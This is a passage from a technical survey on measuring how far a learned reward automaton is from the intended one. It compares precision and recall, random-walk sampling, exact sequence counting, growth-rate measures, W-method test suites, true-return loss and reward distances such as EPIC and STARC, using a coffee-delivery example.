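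In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) use a model to answer membership queries and test the learned automaton in Minecraft. The agent follows a shortest path to an accepting state, and the learner records a counterexample if the path fails or doesn't achieve the goal. To measure how often such tests reveal an error, Chen et al. altered correct automata for collecting 16 kinds of item. The tests exposed the fault in 93.6% of cases on average, but in only 49.1% for emerald ore.

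That average covers faults that execution can reveal. Learning stops once execution succeeds, so an automaton that accepts one working method and rejects all the others would pass. Execution can also fail to reveal a constraint that doesn't affect whether the goal is reached. People supplied four to eight counterexamples for each of three rules, including "sleep at night". Chen and colleagues warn that incorrect counterexamples from people can lead the learner to the wrong automaton. They also warn that if the list of events omits something the instruction depends on, the result may still pass the tests. They don't measure how often either happens.

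A language model's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If the description omits a rule, the model may be wrong about every sequence to which the rule applies, and repeating the question won't help. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) reports that L\* performs well with random errors but poorly with structured ones. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez) studies a teacher whose answer to each membership query is fixed but may be wrong. Its algorithm converges to the right automaton, but the proof requires a perfect answer to every equivalence query. A language model can therefore reduce the number of traces the agent has to try, but something more reliable still has to check the finished automaton.

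## Measuring how far a learned automaton is from the intended one

In benchmark tasks such as OfficeWorld, researchers know the intended automaton, so they can measure how far a learned one is from it. The standard measures come from software engineering, where researchers infer automata from records of a program's behaviour and compare these automata with a reference model.

As before, I is the set of sequences that the intended automaton rewards and H the set that the learned one rewards. Precision is the share of H that is also in I, and recall is the share of I that is also in H:

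precision = |H ∩ I| / |H| and recall = |H ∩ I| / |I|.

A precision below 1 means the learned automaton is over-generalised, and a recall below 1 means it is under-generalised. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov point out in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models* that an accuracy of 50% doesn't show whether a model accepts too much or too little.

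The sets H and I are usually infinite, so the evaluator has to choose which sequences to count and how to weight them. For example, suppose the only events are coffee (c) and office (o), and the learner deletes empty labels. The intended automaton accepts any sequence with a c somewhere before an o. The office-alone automaton accepts any sequence with an o. Its recall is 1 because every proper delivery includes the office, but its precision depends on which sequences are counted and how they are weighted.

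### Random walks through the automata

The most popular method, trace similarity, estimates precision by generating sequences from random walks through the learned automaton. Whenever a walk is in an accepting state, it stops with probability p. Otherwise it follows a random transition. The estimated precision is the share of these sequences that the intended automaton also accepts. Swapping the two automata gives the estimated recall.

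Half of the walks through the office-alone automaton start with c. The intended automaton accepts all of these, since no walk can stop before it reaches an o. The other half start with o, and the intended automaton accepts them only if a c and then another o happen to follow. The precision is therefore

½ + ½ × ((1 − p) / (1 + p))².

This is 0.56 for p = 0.5, 0.83 for p = 0.1 and 0.96 for p = 0.02. The automaton is the same each time, but longer walks are more likely to include coffee by accident.

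In *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, Clun, Shin and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on 82 pairs of reference and inferred models. Changing p from 0.5 to 0.02 changed a model's precision by an average of 36 percentage points and its recall by 52. The walks also favour some sequences over others of the same length, depending on how many transitions leave each state. Since the walks for precision and recall go through different automata, the two scores have different biases.

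A program can instead choose labels at random, so that the automata don't influence which sequences it generates. But in realistic models, both automata reject almost all long random sequences, so the program spends most of its time on sequences that affect neither score.

### Counting every sequence of a given length

Clun and colleagues count sequences exactly instead of sampling them. They build one automaton for the sequences both models accept, one for those only the inferred model accepts, and one for those only the reference model accepts. They then compute how many sequences of each length each automaton accepts, without listing the sequences.

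The calculation uses a generating function, a power series in which the coefficient of zⁿ is the number of accepted sequences of length n. A sequence that the office-alone automaton accepts consists of any number of c's, one o, and then anything. These parts have the generating functions 1/(1 − z), z and 1/(1 − 2z), and their product is

z / ((1 − z)(1 − 2z)), with coefficients 2ⁿ − 1.

For the intended automaton, the parts are any number of o's, one c, any number of further c's, one o, and then anything. Their product is

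z² / ((1 − z)²(1 − 2z)), with coefficients 2ⁿ − n − 1.

The office-alone automaton is therefore wrong about only n sequences of length n, namely those with one or more o's followed by zero or more c's.

| Length | Accepted by the intended automaton | Accepted by the office-alone automaton | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 26 | 31 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 1,023 | 0.99 |
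| 20 | 1,048,555 | 1,048,575 | 0.99998 |

The precision approaches 1 because nearly all long sequences contain coffee before an office by chance. Omitting the coffee step changes the result only for the few that don't.

A score that covers all lengths up to some maximum depends on that maximum. Clun and colleagues computed such scores for the 61 pairs that their program could process within two days. As they varied the maximum length from 0 to 200, precision ranged from 0 to 1 in 20 pairs, and recall did so in 54. They recommend reporting a separate score for each length unless the application suggests a particular maximum.

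For a task automaton, precision and recall also depend on whether the count includes sequences that continue after the first acceptance. The figures in the table include sequences such as ⟨o, c, o⟩, but if the episode ends when the learned automaton accepts, the agent never gets past the first o. If we count only sequences that end at the first acceptance, the office-alone automaton accepts one sequence of each length n (n − 1 c's followed by an o), and the intended automaton accepts n − 1. Up to length 10, the precision is 9/10 and the recall is 9/45, or 0.2. By this count, the automaton that skips a step appears mainly too strict, because it ends many episodes before the agent can make a proper delivery.

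### Measures based on growth rates

*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2020) proposes measures that need no maximum length. The measures must also be monotone, which means that if an automaton already accepts every correct sequence, accepting additional wrong ones must lower its precision.

The comparison starts from topological entropy, which describes how fast the number of accepted sequences grows with length. Entropy alone does not reveal the error in the coffee example. For both automata, the number of accepted sequences roughly doubles with each extra label, so the ratio of the growth rates is exactly 1.

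Polyvyanyy and colleagues fix this by adding a new label that leads from every accepting state back to the start. The modified automaton accepts chains of accepted sequences, and every additional sequence makes the number of possible chains grow faster. The growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that counts the transitions between each pair of states. For the office-alone and intended automata, the matrices are

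[1 1; 1 2] and [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 2],

where semicolons separate the rows. Their largest eigenvalues are about 2.618 and 2.466, so the precision is 2.466 / 2.618 ≈ 0.94.

An automaton that accepts everything, including an episode in which the agent does nothing, has a growth rate of 3 and a precision of 0.82. This precision is lower than the office-alone automaton's, as monotonicity requires, but still high for an automaton that contains no information about the task. The values are therefore more useful for comparing automata than for judging one alone. Monotonicity is still an improvement over earlier precision measures. Polyvyanyy and colleagues tested nine of them, and each violated it in at least one experiment.

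### Test suites that separate two automata

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov use a set of test sequences that is guaranteed to expose any difference between two automata. They build it with the W-method, a technique from software testing, by joining three parts in every possible way:

- a sequence that leads to each state of the reference automaton;
- every sequence of up to k + 1 further labels, including none, where k is the number of extra states in the inferred automaton (or 0 if it has no extra states);
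- a set of endings that distinguishes every pair of reference states.

For the intended coffee automaton, the sequences ⟨⟩, ⟨c⟩ and ⟨c, o⟩ reach the three states, and the endings ⟨⟩ and ⟨o⟩ distinguish them. With k = 0, this gives 11 different tests. The intended automaton accepts six of them. The office-alone automaton accepts those six as well as ⟨o⟩ and ⟨o, o⟩, so its precision is 6/8 = 0.75.

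As an example, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov compare two models of a small text editor. The inferred model accepts three of the seven tests it should accept and none of the 45 it should reject, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.43.

The guarantee makes the W-method good at finding errors, but its scores can be misleading because one test may represent a few wrong sequences or many. In an example from Clun and colleagues, one faulty model wrongly rejects 11 sequences of length up to 10 and another wrongly rejects 64, but the W-method gives the second model the higher recall, 98% compared with 96%. The number of tests also grows exponentially with k. In Clun and colleagues' experiments, the reference models had about 9 states on average and the inferred ones 349, and the W-method finished within two days for only 2 of the 82 pairs.

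The office-alone automaton has now received the following scores, all for the same error.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Random walks, stopping probability 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Random walks, stopping probability 0.02 | 0.96 |
| All sequences of length 3 | 0.57 |
| All sequences of length 10 | 0.99 |
| Growth rates | 0.94 |
| W-method tests | 0.75 |

### Results from specification mining

Precision and recall are still useful for comparing learners under the same conditions. In *specification mining*, which infers models of correct software use from recorded runs, they show how much the rule for merging states matters.

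In *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces*, Kabir, Han and colleagues (2020) compared their tool, SpecMiner, with kTail and Synoptic. The kTail algorithm merges two states if the same events can follow them for the next k steps. Synoptic starts with a very general model and refines it until it satisfies temporal rules found in the traces. For a client of CVS, a version control system, each learner received 20 traces averaging 12 events.

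| Learner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| kTail, k = 1 | 0.002 | 0.528 |
| kTail, k = 2 | 1 | 0.339 |
| Synoptic | 0.244 | 1 |
| SpecMiner | 1 | 1 |

With k = 1, almost every sequence the model accepted was wrong, and it rejected nearly half of the correct ones. With k = 2, which looks one event further ahead, it accepted no wrong sequences but rejected more of the correct ones. SpecMiner matched Synoptic's recall of 1 and raised precision from 0.244 to 1. It looks for repetition within a single trace before combining traces, and adds a loop only if other traces support it.

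The conditions suited SpecMiner. Kabir and colleagues generated the traces from the true model so that they covered every path and used each transition at most twice, and they set SpecMiner to treat two repetitions as evidence of a loop. For two of the other three systems, all the learners scored 1 on both measures.

The paper also describes an error similar to the missing coffee step. An online shop requires regular customers to pay before it ships their goods but lets premium customers pay afterwards. Given one trace of each kind, kTail with k = 1 merges states from the two traces, and the resulting model allows a regular customer's order to end after shipment without payment.

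Better traces can help as much as a better merging rule. In *Adversarial Specification Mining*, Kang and Lo (2020) present DICE, which looks for traces that contradict what it has already inferred. It first extracts temporal rules, such as "a file is always opened before it is read", from runs of an existing test suite. It then evolves new tests, keeping those that come closest to breaking each rule. If the software permits a test that breaks a rule, DICE drops the rule and adds the test's trace to those it uses to build the automaton. Kang and Lo report that the resulting automata were more accurate than those of existing tools and helped a program that tests servers with generated inputs reach more of a file server's code.

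DICE mainly corrects models that are too strict, an error that a reward-seeking agent has little reason to expose. But it can do this automatically because the software itself shows which sequences are allowed. An office environment shows only which sequences are possible, so DICE could find out that an agent can enter the office without coffee, but not whether the designer wants to reward this.

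### Why the scores don't predict the agent's behaviour

Precision at length 10 gives each of the 1,023 accepted sequences the same weight, but a trained agent picks the one with the highest discounted reward. Under the office-alone automaton this is ⟨o⟩, one of the few it wrongly accepts. The agent goes straight to the office and earns a true reward of 0, although the automaton's precision is 0.99 and its recall is 1. If we measured precision on the agent's own episodes, it would be 0.

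Low recall can be just as misleading, because it can overstate the harm to the agent. Suppose a strict automaton accepts a sequence only if its first two events are coffee and then office. It accepts 2ⁿ⁻² sequences of length n, so at length 10 its recall is 256 / 1,013 ≈ 0.25. But if the best route goes to the coffee machine and then to the office, the agent takes that route and loses nothing.

The same problem affects guarantees for learners that test their automata on random sequences. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn reward machines from a teacher who says which of two sequences is better. When the teacher can't compare whole automata, the algorithm checks its hypothesis on sampled sequences and guarantees that the result is probably approximately correct, which roughly means that its error rate on sequences drawn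 the same way is very likely to be below a chosen limit. If the samples are random sequences of ten coffee and office events, the office-alone automaton is wrong on 10 of the 1,024 possible sequences. That meets a limit of 1%, and there is a 37% chance that 100 random tests would all miss the error.

### The true return that the agent loses

A measure for reward automata should depend on what happens when an agent optimises them. Let J_I(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under the intended automaton and J_H(π) the same under the learned one. The loss of true return is

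loss(H) = max J_I(π) − J_I(π_H),

where the maximum is over all policies and π_H is a policy that maximises J_H. If several policies tie for the best under H, a cautious designer uses the one with the lowest J_I. Dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible J_I gives a share between 0 and 1.

The table shows this share for the two faulty automata in three buildings. Their precision and recall are the same in every building.

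| Building | Office-alone automaton | Strict automaton |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the office and the coffee machine separately | 100% | 0% |
| The coffee machine blocks the way to the office | 0% | 0% |
| The office blocks the way to the coffee machine | 100% | 100% |

In the third building, every delivery has to begin with a visit to the office, so the strict automaton never gives a reward. All policies then score the same, including those that never deliver coffee.

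Computing the loss requires the true reward, a model or simulator of the environment with its starting positions, and the best policy under the learned automaton. This is easy in OfficeWorld because a program only has to track the agent's cell and the states of both automata. For the office-alone automaton, there are at most 108 × 2 × 3 = 648 combinations. The program can therefore compute the best policy exactly, but the result applies only to that building.

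In larger environments, the evaluation has to use a trained agent in place of the best policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this takes a lot of computation and mixes errors in the reward with failures of training. An agent that earns little true reward may have a bad automaton or may have learned badly. Poor training can also make the automaton look better than it is, if the agent hasn't found the shortcut yet.

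A person can still judge the trained agent's episodes if nobody has written down the intended automaton. If 60 randomly chosen episodes are all proper deliveries, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's episodes are wrong. As with the coffee-first agent, this check can't reveal a withheld reward.

Studies of reinforcement learning often report regret, a similar-sounding but usually different measure. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines regret as how much less reward an agent earns than an ideal agent using the same reward machine. An agent that takes the shortcut perfectly has no regret by this definition, because the ideal agent would take it too.

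### Distances between reward functions

A distance between two reward functions can estimate the possible harm without training an agent. Comparing the rewards transition by transition doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two functions rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large difference but leaves the ranking unchanged. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

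*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions. EPIC first removes differences that come only from potential-based shaping or scale, then measures how strongly the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen distribution of states and actions. It doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so a learned automaton's errors on sequences that can't occur in the environment can still affect the score. A later distance, DARD, uses these probabilities, but its original paper doesn't prove a bound on the loss of return.

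STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances with such a bound. One version works in three steps:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its value in state s. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s by the expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′). This removes shaping and any differences that cancel out over the possible next states.
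2. Divide all the results by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares), which removes scale.
3. Take the distance between the two standardised reward functions and halve it.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a result near 0 means the two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a result near 1 means the orders are almost opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are at right angles after step 2, so the result is √2 / 2, or about 0.71.

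For example, in a small version of the Coffee task, the agent makes a single choice among four routes and each automaton gives at most one reward. As in the earlier example, the discount factor is 0.9, the office is 3 steps away and delivering coffee directly takes 10 steps. Visiting the office first and then delivering coffee takes 14.

| Route | Intended automaton | Office-alone automaton | Strict automaton |
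|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Coffee, office | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Office, coffee, office | 0.254 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STARC distance from the intended automaton | 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Share of true return lost in the worst case | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a single choice, step 1 just subtracts each column's average from the entries in that column. The office-alone automaton is almost as far from the intended one as an unrelated reward would be, even though its precision at length 10 is 0.99.

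The strict automaton has a distance of 0.33 although its best policy loses no true return, because STARC covers every change of policy that the learned reward would allow, not just the change to the best policy. Under the strict automaton, an agent that delivers coffee by way of the office could switch to staying at the start without losing any learned reward, but its true return would fall from 0.254 to 0. A half-trained agent might do this, so the distance is informative if training could stop early. If the agent will certainly reach the best policy, the loss formula is more accurate.

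Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance d limits the damage. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (max J_I − min J_I) × d

of true return, where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen version of STARC. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so whenever d is large, some switch that the learned reward allows must do substantial damage. EPIC guarantees neither bound. The 2022 definition of reward hacking only classifies a pair of rewards as hackable or not, whereas these bounds measure how bad the worst change can be. However, U may be large, so the upper bound can be much higher than the actual loss.

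Skalse and colleagues measured how well several distances correlate with the loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other, using 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates were far too high. Without the halving in step 3, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the five reward functions in the expected order.

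No published work appears to have applied EPIC, DARD or STARC to learned reward machines. Their definitions allow it, because the learned and intended rewards are both ordinary reward functions once the state includes the environment's state and the states of both machines. In the closest example, Hsiung and colleagues evaluate learned reward machines by how much true reward a policy loses if it is optimal under the learned machine.
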